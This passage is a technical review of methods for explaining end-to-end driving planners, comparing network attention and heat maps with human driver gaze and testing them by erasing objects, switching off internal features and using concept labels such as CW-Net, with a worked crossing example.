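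To compare the two methods, Xia and colleagues showed laboratory viewers 200 clips from DR(eye)VE. The laboratory maps highlighted more of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists than the original drivers' maps did. Some of that difference must come from pooling, since several people will look at more objects than one driver. Online raters, asked which map was closer to where a good driver would look, chose the laboratory map in 71 percent of trials and the real driver's in 29 percent. In a separate comparison, raters chose maps predicted by a neural network over the laboratory maps in 41 percent of trials. People's idea of where a good driver looks evidently differs from where drivers actually look.

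*DADA-2000* (Fang, Yan et al., 2019) used 2,000 online videos of accidents. Twenty experienced drivers watched them in a darkened room, with at least five viewers per clip, and imagined that they were driving. Fang and colleagues kept each viewer's gaze points instead of averaging them, to preserve the differences between people. The points were scattered in ordinary traffic and drew together when the object involved in the crash appeared. But viewers saw 40 clips in a row, mostly of the same type of accident, so they may have learned what to look for. They also watched each video a second time with instructions to find the crash object.

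Laboratory viewers do not steer a car and face no danger. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that the laboratory cannot fully reproduce how drivers respond in real traffic, and that gaze data show where people looked, which may not be where they should have looked. In *AEGIS*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise in which 20 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and drove through a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All participants met the same situations while controlling the car, which made individual differences visible. In similar scenes, one participant looked mainly at the roadside fence and another at the vehicle ahead.

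*Where, What, Why* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newer W3DA dataset, which merges DR(eye)VE, BDD-A, DADA-2000 and a fourth collection without adding new eye-tracking data. It keeps 69,980 frames in which the scene or the gaze changed noticeably, and adds to each a written description of what the driver was looking at and a reason for looking there. A vision-language model drafted these descriptions and reasons from the image and the gaze map, and human experts corrected them. Nobody asked the drivers why they looked where they did, so the reasons are informed guesses.

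Ke, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Scene to Object* that this way of labelling has a further problem, because a model that sees the whole photograph may describe a striking object that nobody looked at. Their revised version, G-W3DA, has the model find the bright areas of the gaze map before identifying the objects there. G-W3DA also gives each object its own mask.

### Three measures of similarity

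Let *h*ᵢ be the share of human gaze at place *i*, and *m*ᵢ the share of the model's heat map there. Each set of shares adds up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the formula that Porres and colleagues used as a training penalty, with human gaze in place of their object mask:

KL = sum over places of *h*ᵢ × ln(*h*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

It is 0 for identical maps and grows as they differ. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

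The correlation coefficient (CC) measures whether the two maps rise and fall together:

CC = sum of (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*) / √(sum of (*h*ᵢ − *h̄*)² × sum of (*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)²)

Here *h̄* and *m̄* are the averages of the two maps. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) uses the individual points where people's eyes rested, without blurring them into a map. It rescales the model's map to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the rescaled values at those points. An NSS of 1 means that the map's values where people looked were, on average, one standard deviation above the average for the whole map.

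Suppose the crossing scene has only four places to look, and the driver looks at the pedestrian six times, the queued car twice, the road once and elsewhere once. Model A's attention view roughly matches these proportions. A second map swaps the driver's shares for the pedestrian and the car, giving the pedestrian 20% and the car 60%.

| | Pedestrian | Queued car | Road | Elsewhere | KL | CC | NSS |
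|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gaze | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Model A's map | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Car-centred map | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.439 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

For Model A, the KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3), or 0.109 − 0.081 = 0.028 nats. The road and "elsewhere" add nothing because each has the same share in both maps. For the car-centred map, the divergence is 0.6 × ln 3 − 0.2 × ln 3 = 0.439 nats.

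KL increases mainly when a map leaves out what people looked at. If a map gave the pedestrian a share of only 0.001, the pedestrian term alone would be 3.8 nats. Highlighting irrelevant places increases it much less. A map that halved the human's shares for the pedestrian, car and road and put the remaining 0.55 "elsewhere" would score 0.453, hardly worse than the car-centred map.

Real maps have thousands of locations, so their scores look very different. Zhou and colleagues' gaze predictor, among the best when published, had a KL of 1.22, a CC of 0.58 and an NSS of 5.4 in normal driving. KL and NSS also depend on resolution and blurring, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

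### The pull of the vanishing point

Drivers spend much of their time looking at the vanishing point, where the road disappears into the distance. A heat map with a fixed bright spot there will match human gaze in most frames, whatever is happening on the road. Xia and colleagues warn that networks trained on DR(eye)VE tend to become "vanishing point detectors".

Suppose a map that always highlights the same spot has a correlation of 0.7 with human gaze in the 80 percent of frames where little happens, and 0.1 in the rest. Its average correlation is 0.58. A map that follows pedestrians and traffic lights, with a correlation of 0.5 in every frame, would have a lower average even though it matches human gaze far better when something happens.

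Palazzi and colleagues compared the gaze map for each frame with the average map for the same drive and found a correlation below 0.3 in about 20 percent of frames. They sorted these frames by hand into measurement errors, inattention (such as looking at an advertisement), personal interest (such as reading a sign on an unfamiliar road) and looks that were part of a manoeuvre such as turning or overtaking. Only the last group is a good test of whether a model highlights what the driving task requires a driver to look at.

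The choice of measure can hide the problem. Zhuang and colleagues compared their gaze predictor with a fixed spot in the centre of the image. The predictor scored much better on KL (2.11 against 6.27) and correlation (0.46 against 0.16), but only slightly better on NSS (0.54 against 0.52). Judged by NSS alone, the network would seem to have learned almost nothing beyond looking straight ahead.

Any reported match with human gaze therefore needs to be compared with a baseline that always predicts the same fixed spot, and preferably needs a separate score for the frames in which drivers looked away from the road ahead.

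### Network heat maps beside real gaze

*Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction* (Hwu, Levy and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's attribution maps with DR(eye)VE gaze in 56,266 frames, excluding uneventful ones. The researchers made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network's layers to divide its output among the pixels. They tested three versions of one network: one with random weights, one that had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and one that had also learned to predict the car's steering and speed.

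The match with human gaze improved with each step, with cosine similarity rising from 0.0091 to 0.0111 to 0.0133 (maps with the same pattern score 1). Hwu and colleagues had predicted this order, and the driving version also emphasised traffic lights more. But all three values are close to zero, and the random network matched human gaze best of the three by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pixels from dark to bright.

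The improvement from the second version to the third is also hard to interpret. Only the small final layers learned from driving, and in the object-recognition version these layers were still random. Replacing random layers with trained ones might have changed the maps even if the training task had not been driving.

Hwu and colleagues also compared the drivers' gaze with the output of DeepGaze II, a program that predicts where people look in ordinary pictures and produces no driving output. Its cosine similarity to the drivers' gaze was the same as the driving network's (0.0133), and its rank correlation was nearly twice as high.

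Zhuang and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated car's throttle and brake, then compared what the networks highlighted with the output of a gaze predictor. Without any gaze training, the correlation was 0.24 when following another car and 0.18 when turning left across traffic. Networks that had first copied human drivers' actions reached 0.32 and 0.21. The predictor's output had a correlation of only 0.46 with real gaze, so these figures are weak evidence of how closely the networks matched an actual driver.

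### Driving models that learn from gaze

A driving model might learn better by using human gaze if gaze marks the important parts of a scene. *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (Xia, Kim and colleagues, 2019) was an early test of this idea, using a model based on the structure of the eye. The fovea, which provides sharp vision, covers only about two degrees of the visual field, and the rest is blurry. The model received each dashcam frame at a tenth of its original width and height, plus two sharp crops from places where people would look, according to a gaze predictor. From these, it predicted what the car's speed would be one second later.

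| Sharp crops | Average speed error |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 km/h |
| Random places | 11.2 km/h |
| Always the centre | 9.4 km/h |
| The two likeliest gaze points | 9.1 km/h |
| Places drawn at random in proportion to predicted gaze | 8.5 km/h |

Using predicted gaze to place the crops helped, and more so when pedestrians were involved. Most of the gain over the central crops came from choosing crop locations at random, which spread the crops over more of the scene. When the model spread them even more widely, they followed predicted gaze much less closely, but the error rose only to 8.7 km/h. The test was open-loop and did not include a comparison with crops around detected cars and pedestrians, which might have worked just as well.

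*M2DA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested predicted gaze in closed-loop driving in the CARLA simulator. It used the gaze as a mask to reweight parts of the camera image before the planner received it. Adding gaze to the full system raised the driving score from 69.8 to 72.6, but scores varied by more than 5 points across the three runs of each version. With gaze, the car committed fewer infractions but completed less of its routes, an average of 89.7 percent compared with 95.1 percent without it. Gaze may have made the car more careful, but the results are too noisy to be sure.

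AEGIS trains a network's attention to resemble predicted human gaze by penalising the KL divergence between them. The penalty applies only for the first 500 training steps, after which the network can change its attention freely. The network learns by trial and error in the CARLA simulator, with rewards for finishing and penalties for crashing. Its input is a simulator image in which every object is already correctly labelled, and it controls only the throttle and brake.

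In an unfamiliar town, AEGIS completed 62 percent of car-following runs without a collision. The same network completed 18 percent without gaze guidance, and one that had first copied human actions completed 46 percent. For left turns, the figures were 65 percent for AEGIS, 33 percent without gaze guidance and 23 percent for the network that had first copied human actions. These are averages over five trained copies of each network, and the car-following results in particular varied greatly.

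Zhuang and colleagues also tested other sources of guidance, to separate the effect of human gaze from that of any sensible guidance. They used four scenarios where parked or queuing vehicles hide a pedestrian or another car. The average success rate was 75 percent with gaze guidance, 56 percent with no guidance and 51 percent with random guidance. It was 72 percent with guidance from class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that involves no eye-tracking. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from directing the network to relevant objects, which can be found without human gaze.

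In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) have a vision-language-action model choose an object before it plans. The model writes a short description of the object, such as "the red traffic light", adds a reference to one small patch of the image, and then writes a plan and a path. They trained one version to predict gaze on W3DA, where it beat earlier predictors on most measures, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.67.

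The version that drives learned from one annotator's choices of the object that mattered in a scene, not from gaze. The annotator labelled 13.1 percent of the NAVSIM training scenes, mostly by choosing from software suggestions. For scenes involving traffic lights or giving way, the software's input included the path the car later took. The labels are therefore closer to after-the-fact explanations than to a record of what a driver noticed. Vehicles make up 84 percent of the chosen objects and pedestrians 3 percent.

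On NAVSIM's PDM Score, FocusDrive reached 88.9 after learning from examples, compared with 87.6 for a version that reasoned only in text. Further training by trial and error raised the scores to 91.1 and 90.2 respectively. Replacing the image patches with ordinary coordinates for the object's position gave 88.3 at the first stage, which preserved about half of the gain. FocusDrive's extra practice at describing and locating objects accounts for another 0.3 points. These modest but consistent gains support the idea that naming a relevant object before planning is useful.

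None of these four projects trained a model on one person's gaze together with that same person's driving. The 2019 model learned from the gaze of laboratory viewers and the speeds of other people driving. M2DA learned to drive by imitating a rule-based program, and AEGIS learned from rewards. Better driving in these tests is evidence that gaze points to useful parts of the image, but not that the models learned how people act on what they see.

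### From looking alike to deciding alike

By all three measures, Model A's map is far closer to the human's than the car-centred map is. Yet Model A brakes only for the queued car, so the car-centred map would explain its decision more faithfully, but someone judging the maps by their similarity to human gaze would reject it.

A model's map can match where drivers look without affecting how the model drives, because producing human-like maps doesn't require human-like driving, or any driving at all. DeepGaze II, for example, produces them without driving. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that general-purpose vision-language models, with no training on gaze, prioritise much the same places as people searching a scene, even when the object being searched for is absent. The models seem to have learned where things usually are. A driving model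 built on such a network could inherit this pattern whether or not its planner used it.

Even when the highlighted object affects the decision, gaze doesn't show how. Two drivers may look at the same pedestrian, and one brakes while the other keeps going, judging that the crossing will be clear in time. AEGIS had the most human-like attention of the networks in its tests, but it still failed in more than a third of its car-following and left-turn runs in an unfamiliar town.

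Zhuang and colleagues found that networks with more human-like attention earned higher rewards. Similarity to predicted gaze accounted for 38 percent of the variation in reward in left turns and 13 percent in car following, though the car-following result could easily be chance. Each analysis covered 15 networks, five from each training method. Gaze training might have improved both the similarity and the driving, which would produce the same pattern even if neither affected the other.

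A mismatch is equally hard to interpret. People have to move their eyes because they see sharply in only one small area, and while they check one thing they rely on memory and peripheral vision for the rest. A car's cameras record a pedestrian, a queued car and a cyclist behind at once and in similar detail. A model can use all three together, and its attention map would then differ from any driver's gaze without anything being wrong. In left turns, AEGIS put 33.5 percent of its attention on other vehicles, compared with 22 percent for predicted human gaze, which may well be an improvement. The networks guided by class activation maps were less human-like than AEGIS in all four scenarios with hidden road users, but drove almost as well.

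A map that highlights something unexpected can sometimes be a useful warning. In the town where they trained, AEGIS and the unguided network both completed 71 percent of left turns, but in one example AEGIS highlighted the oncoming vehicle while the unguided network highlighted the pavement. In a new town, AEGIS completed 65 percent of turns and the unguided network only 33 percent. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the unguided network had been timing its turns by the wrong cue. This is plausible, but the lower success rate shows only that something the network had learned did not carry over to the new town. To find out whether the pavement was the cue, they would have had to change it and see whether the car still turned at the same moment.

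## Testing whether the highlighted evidence changed the decision

A heat map suggests what a driving model used. To check, an engineer can change that part of the scene and see whether the decision changes. The test has five steps:

1. Run the planner on the recorded scene and save its path.
2. Choose a region of the image, such as the one the heat map ranks highest.
3. Remove the region or replace it with something else, leaving every other input unchanged.
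4. Run the planner again and measure how far the new path is from the first.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a region of the same size that should not matter, such as empty road, because almost any edit moves a path slightly.

In the crossing scene, Model A's attention view gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.5 and the queued car 0.3, but the test of whether they changed the decision gives a different result.

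| Erased from the image | Position after 4 s | Stops at | Average change in path over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 m | 25 m | – |
| A patch of empty road | 24 m | 25 m | 0 m |
| The pedestrian | 24 m | 25 m | 0 m |
| The queued car | 40 m | Does not stop | 7.5 m |

When the queued car is erased, Model A drives over the crossing at 10 m/s while the pedestrian is still on it. The queued car therefore caused the braking, although the heat map highlighted the pedestrian more strongly.

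Erasing the pedestrian alone would not have settled this. *DROID* (2021) gives the example of a driver stopped behind another car at a red light, who would still stop for the light if the car vanished. A planner that responds to both could seem to ignore each one when only that one is erased, like the network that could follow either lane marking. The last row of the table rules out that possibility at the crossing, because the pedestrian alone does not make Model A brake.

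The car's recorded motion can also hide the effect of erasing a pedestrian. Once the human driver has begun to brake, the planner's input includes that deceleration, even after the pedestrian is erased. A planner that needs to see the pedestrian to start braking, but keeps braking because the car is already slowing, would then seem not to need the pedestrian. Testing a frame from before the braking starts is more reliable.

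*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) describes an early version of the test. A network predicts whether the driver will stop or go. When it predicts a stop, software removes one object at a time by setting its pixels to 0, then identifies the object whose removal shifts the prediction most towards "go". *Potential Field as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) describes a version that replaces the removed object with generated background instead.

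Both papers use the method to find the object that influenced the driver, but the test shows only what influenced the network's prediction. If Model A made the predictions, the method would select the queued car as the reason the human stopped.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The same idea can score a whole heat map. *RISE* (2018) introduced two such scores for image classifiers, on the grounds that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision. For the deletion score, software removes pixels, most important first, and plots the network's confidence in its original answer. With a good map, confidence falls quickly, so the area under the curve is small. For the insertion score, software adds pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a larger area under the curve is better.

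A planned path has no confidence value, so the score can instead be the similarity between the new and original outputs, as in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020). Suppose the score is 1 when Model A's path is unchanged and 0 when the car drives on at 10 m/s, which it also does when the image is blank. The previous section compared two maps of the crossing, each with four regions. One was Model A's attention view, and the other put most of its weight on the queued car.

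| Regions removed or added | Deletion: attention view | Deletion: car-centred map | Insertion: attention view | Insertion: car-centred map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under the curve | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.875 |

The car-centred map does better on both scores, although it matched human gaze much less closely. But the curves depend only on the order of the regions, so a map that gave the car 0.26 and the pedestrian 0.25 would score just as well.

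*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion's first steps stay close to the original photograph, while insertion starts from a black image unlike any real input. Sharp maps also tend to score well on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion.

Yang, Liu and colleagues, whose method hides patches of the images from six cameras, used both scores to check their maps. On UniAD, their deletion area was 0.154, compared with 0.340 for maps made by RISE's random masking, and their insertion area was 0.776, compared with 0.735. Their method chooses patches by almost the same criteria that the two curves measure, so the good scores confirm that the search works but are weaker as independent evidence for the maps.

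### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether attribution maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. A map that looks much the same after either change cannot explain what the original network learned.

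Grad-CAM passed the test, as did plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. Its pictures, and those made by combining it with Grad-CAM, barely changed when the weights were random. With some other methods, the pixel values changed but the picture still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomised many layers. An edge detector, which involves no training, produced strikingly similar pictures.

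These results matter for driving because road scenes have strong edges where viewers expect a driver to look, such as at lane markings, kerbs and vehicles. The sharpened form of Grad-CAM described earlier is the combination that failed, so a crisp outline around a pedestrian may come from edges in the photograph rather than from the model.

VisualBackProp would fail part of the first check by design, because it leaves out three PilotNet layers, and randomising those layers would not change the map.

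Passing these checks is only a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM passes, but it can still produce the misleading blank map described earlier.

### The dispute over attention

Unlike a map computed from outside the network, attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, but they still may not explain its predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this on networks that process text in *Attention is not Explanation*. The weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

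Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test must take the whole model into account. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the related objection that changing attention weights without retraining the rest of the network can bias the result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests:

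- give every input equal weight
- train the network several times from different random starts, to see how much the weights vary anyway
- transfer the weights, frozen, into a separate diagnostic model
- train a complete network to make the same predictions with different attention

Even the reliable alternative weights did poorly in the diagnostic model, so the weights the network originally learned seem to contain some useful information.

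Jain and Wallace's alternatives are a serious problem if an explanation has to be the only pattern of weights that could have produced the decision, but much less of a problem if it only has to be informative about how this particular network works. According to the 2023 survey, the debate is likely to continue.

An engineer can use some of these tests on a driving model without settling the definition. If replacing the attention weights with equal weights barely changes the planned path, the attention view cannot show why the car braked. Retraining the model is also informative. Kim and Canny's networks steered about equally well with visibly different attention maps.

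The numerical results carry over less well to driving planners, because both papers studied recurrent text networks, while many planners stack several attention layers and receive the car's speed and route separately from the image. In some planners, the attention weights aren't available. SparseDrive, for example, uses fast attention code that never outputs them, so *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) removed road users one at a time and measured the change in the planned path.

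### Causal confusion

That audit also found a more serious problem, which is that some road users that should not have affected SparseDrive's plan influenced it more, on average, than those that should have. The 150 irrelevant road users it flagged had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for the 64 relevant ones. The other 3,151 irrelevant road users had little effect, averaging 0.005.

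A planner that learns by imitation can easily acquire such habits. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes an imagined car whose camera also sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings could learn to brake when the light is on. It would predict the recorded braking well, but on the road it would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. If the dashboard were hidden, the network would have to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

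De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is now usually called causal confusion. The network learns to use a cue that accompanies the human's action without causing it. This could have happened to Model A if the drivers in its training data mostly braked at crossings when traffic was also queuing beyond them, because the queue would then have predicted the braking almost as well as the pedestrians did.

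A telltale sign is that extra information makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulator based on the game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared two networks that differed only in whether they were given the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out recordings better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and collided more often, though the collision counts varied widely.

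To fix this, the researchers first train one network that can work with any combination of cues. During training, they multiply each cue by a random 0 or 1 and include in the network's input which cues were kept. Three cues (the pedestrian, the queued car and the brake light) give 2³ = 8 combinations, each producing a version of the network. The researchers then let the versions drive and compare their rewards, or ask an expert what to do in situations where the versions choose different actions. At an occupied crossing with no queue, only versions that use the pedestrian cue would stop.

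However, a camera image is not already divided into separate cues. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues showed their method working in simplified environments where they had added the misleading cue themselves.

Researchers have since found many forms of the problem. In one, a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. *CausalVAD* (2026) warns that a planner could learn to slow down at every junction because other cars usually brake there, then react slowly to a braking car elsewhere. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human gaze during training to reduce networks' reliance on irrelevant cues.

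*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers instead blame feedback, in which the network's own actions lead it into situations missing from its training data. Whatever the problem is called, the paper finds that each case has needed its own fix or costly repeated queries to an expert, and that no specialised fix has been shown to work in another case.

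*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) describes the typical pattern of causal confusion as low error on recordings but poor performance in closed loop.

### Switching off features inside a planner

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) intervened inside the network instead of editing the image. Their main example is GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate paths and has a separate output for each of NAVSIM's rules. Just before scoring, GTRS represents each candidate in its scene as a list of numbers, each of which can mix several unrelated meanings. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts the list into 256 features, allows only 64 to be active at once, then rebuilds the list from them.

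Motzkus and Bernhard measured a feature's influence by setting it to its average value and recording how each score changed. One feature that responds to a close vehicle ahead also affected the score for obeying traffic lights. They think GTRS learned this link because a close vehicle often means there is a junction, which would be another case of causal confusion.

They then switched off one feature that had lowered several of the scores, along with two closely related features. On NAVSIM's extended rules, the overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 that GTRS scored without the autoencoder. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and the collision score from 0.918 to 0.972. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the edited planner was safer partly because it covered less ground.

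This is good evidence that the three features affected the choice of path. But Motzkus and Bernhard don't establish what the features represent, so it is unclear which evidence GTRS stopped using. They also don't report what happens when three random features are switched off, the equivalent of erasing a patch of empty road. A larger autoencoder scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, so the choice of autoencoder alone can produce more than half of the improvement. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM is an open-loop test.

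They also removed whole inputs. Removing the rear camera from another planner, iPad, changed none of its features, so the camera apparently contributed nothing. Their heat maps were less reliable, because a feature may represent lighting or the car's speed, which a heat map can't show well, and because the structure of GTRS tends to make the centre of the image bright whatever the feature means.

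### Using heat maps to predict errors

A heat map could still be useful as a warning if it looks different when the planner is about to make a mistake. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) tested this by training a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its VisualBackProp maps, counting errors above 5 degrees as failures. On fairly straight roads, where the steering angle was under 30 degrees, the second network caught 42 percent of failures, compared with 18 percent for a network that received the camera images. In the sharpest turns, both caught 68 percent. The paper doesn't report false alarms, so a network that warned more often could have looked better without being more accurate.

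Yang, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to the six-camera planners BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. The three measures of concentration that they used to identify collisions were each map's entropy across all the images, how widely the heat spread within each image, and how unevenly it fell across the cameras. The last is a Gini coefficient:

*G* = sum over all ordered pairs of cameras of |*m*ᵢ − *m*ⱼ| / (2 × 6 × total heat)

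Here *m*ᵢ is the heat in camera *i*. *G* is 0 if every camera has the same amount of heat, and 0.83 if one camera has all of it.

Together, the three numbers also had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with displacement error for each planner. The relationship held on scenes the researchers had not used to fit it. When they flagged the 10 percent of new samples with the highest predicted error, they caught 40 to 42 percent of the tenth with the highest actual error, about four times as many as by chance. Roughly six in ten of the flagged samples were false alarms.

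Entropy was the most informative number for BridgeAD and UniAD, but spread within each image was the most informative for GenAD, so engineers would have to fit the warning to each planner. The result depended only partly on how the researchers made the maps. With RISE's maps, a colliding plan scored as riskier than a safe one on the same numbers 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent with the researchers' own maps.

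For UniAD, the car's speed alone predicted displacement error (correlation 0.40) better than the heat maps did. Errors in metres naturally grow with speed. Combining the maps with speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation to 0.48, so the maps added information.

Even a reliable warning would not show whether the planner was using the right evidence. Model A's attribution map would be concentrated on the queued car. A planner that braked only for the pedestrian would have an equally concentrated map, and both maps could trigger the same warning.

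### Edited images and real scenes

Erasing part of an image can create an input unlike anything in the planner's training data. If an engineer blacks out the queued car, Model A might brake for the black rectangle as it would for a vehicle, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the car had not mattered. A planner might also react to an erased patch that had contained nothing relevant, which would make that region look important.

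*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes one response, called remove-and-retrain. Researchers delete the highlighted pixels from all the training images and train a new network, so that such images are familiar to it. If its accuracy drops sharply, the pixels contained useful information. But the new network may use different evidence from the old one. For example, if every queued car were removed from Model A's training data, the new network might learn to brake for pedestrians.

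More realistic edits allow researchers to keep the original network. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared three programs that fill the gap left by a removed object. Five people rated the results on a scale of 1 to 5, and the best program averaged 4.61, compared with 3.40 and 3.65 for the others. The best program also removes shadows and reflections, which could reveal the missing object. The researchers discarded edits that left other clues, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights.

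Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used realistic image edits to test how six driving models respond to pedestrians. They erased a pedestrian near the car's route and filled in the background. For comparison, they darkened the original image to look like night, which left the pedestrian visible. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image, in 8.5 percent of the erased versions and in 89.9 percent of the darkened ones. Pasting similar patches onto empty road suggested that flaws in the editing accounted for 5 to 17 percent of the measured effect.

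Across 246 NAVSIM scenes, erasing the pedestrian moved the planned path further than darkening the image did in only 4 to 23 percent of cases, depending on the model. Many of the recorded cars were standing still, so the researchers also ran the models with the speed input set to 4 and 8 m/s. This gave 787 cases in which the path planned with the pedestrian erased came within 1 m of the pedestrian's later position. Including the pedestrian moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9 percent).

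Displacement error would not have revealed this, because erasing the pedestrian on nuScenes changed each model's average distance from the human path by at most 0.07 m. DiffusionDrive rarely reached pedestrians, largely because it planned to drive only half as far as the human.

The results are striking, but the test was open-loop and covered only 2.5 seconds. Pairing a speed of 8 m/s with images from a stationary car also gave the models an unfamiliar input. The darkened images are an imperfect comparison because a careful driver might slow down at night, although three of the models planned to go faster.

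*ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts a hazard into the planned path instead of removing one. This avoids cases where a second cause keeps the car braking after the first is removed. Alpamayo 1.5 collided in more than half of the samples, even when told to stop immediately.

In a simulator, engineers can remove a pedestrian and rerun the scene from before the car began to brake, so the car's speed and the surrounding traffic also change. But if a planner was trained on real footage, the simulated images may be unlike its training data. SimLingo had the reverse problem. It was trained in a simulator, and when Yang, Huang and colleagues tested it on real images, its path moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. The team plans to rebuild real scenes in three dimensions and to record the same places with and without a pedestrian.

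Testing on a track avoids image editing. Engineers could put a dummy pedestrian on a crossing and a soft replica of a car beyond it, then run Model A with both, each alone, and neither. Model A would stop for the replica whether or not the dummy was there, and hit the dummy when the replica was gone. But the network may not recognise a dummy as a person, and each run takes time. Track tests are therefore most useful for confirming a few important results from edited images or simulation.

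## Concept labels and named features inside the planner

A heat map can highlight the queued car at the crossing, but it can't show how the network interpreted that patch of the image. Some researchers instead work with named parts of the planner, such as "close to cyclist". If the decision really depends on a named part, an engineer can run an intervention test by changing that part's value and rerunning the rest of the planner, without editing any images.

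The best-known example is CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tested on a real car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, and *Nature* published the final version in September 2026. The study's error rates and questionnaire results below come from the preprint.

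### How CW-Net works

CW-Net starts from a planner trained on human driving to score candidate paths by how human-like they are. The planner converts each candidate path *i*, together with the scene, into a list of internal numbers *z*ᵢ, which its last layer turns into a score *r*ᵢ. Softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, then converts the candidates' scores into probabilities.

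CW-Net replaces the last layer with two new parts. A concept classifier *g* assigns each label a value between 0 and 1, and a new scoring layer *h* calculates the score from those values:

*c*ᵢ = *g*(*z*ᵢ)

*r*ᵢ = *h*(*c*ᵢ)

The scoring layer receives only the label values *c*ᵢ, so anything that affects the choice of path has to pass through them. The values must also differ between candidate paths, or every path would get the same score.

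Both parts learn at the same time, by reducing a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = choice loss + λ × label loss

The choice loss is high when CW-Net chooses different paths from the ones it should imitate, and the label loss is high when the classifier gets labels wrong. The constant λ sets the balance between them. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled examples and designed CW-Net to mimic the original planner's decisions. Motional's own account, *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), puts the difference in driving ability between CW-Net and leading planners at less than 1 percent.

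Suppose Model A had this structure, with the labels "approaching stopped vehicle" and "approaching pedestrian". Its scoring layer multiplies the vehicle value by −4 and the pedestrian value by 0. Driving on has a value of 0.9 for both labels and scores −3.6. Stopping has a value of 0.2 for both and scores −0.8, so the softmax function gives it a probability of 94 percent. If an engineer sets the vehicle label to 0 for both options, the scores become equal and the model no longer favours stopping. Setting the pedestrian label to 0 changes neither score.

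If a screen showed every label with a high value for driving on, it would therefore list both the pedestrian and the queued car, although only the queued car made Model A brake. A faithful display would need to show both each label's value and how much it changed the score.

### The cone, the cyclist and the parked cars

Motional put CW-Net on a test car with an experienced safety driver. Tomov says the planner was an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which gave the researchers mistakes to explain.

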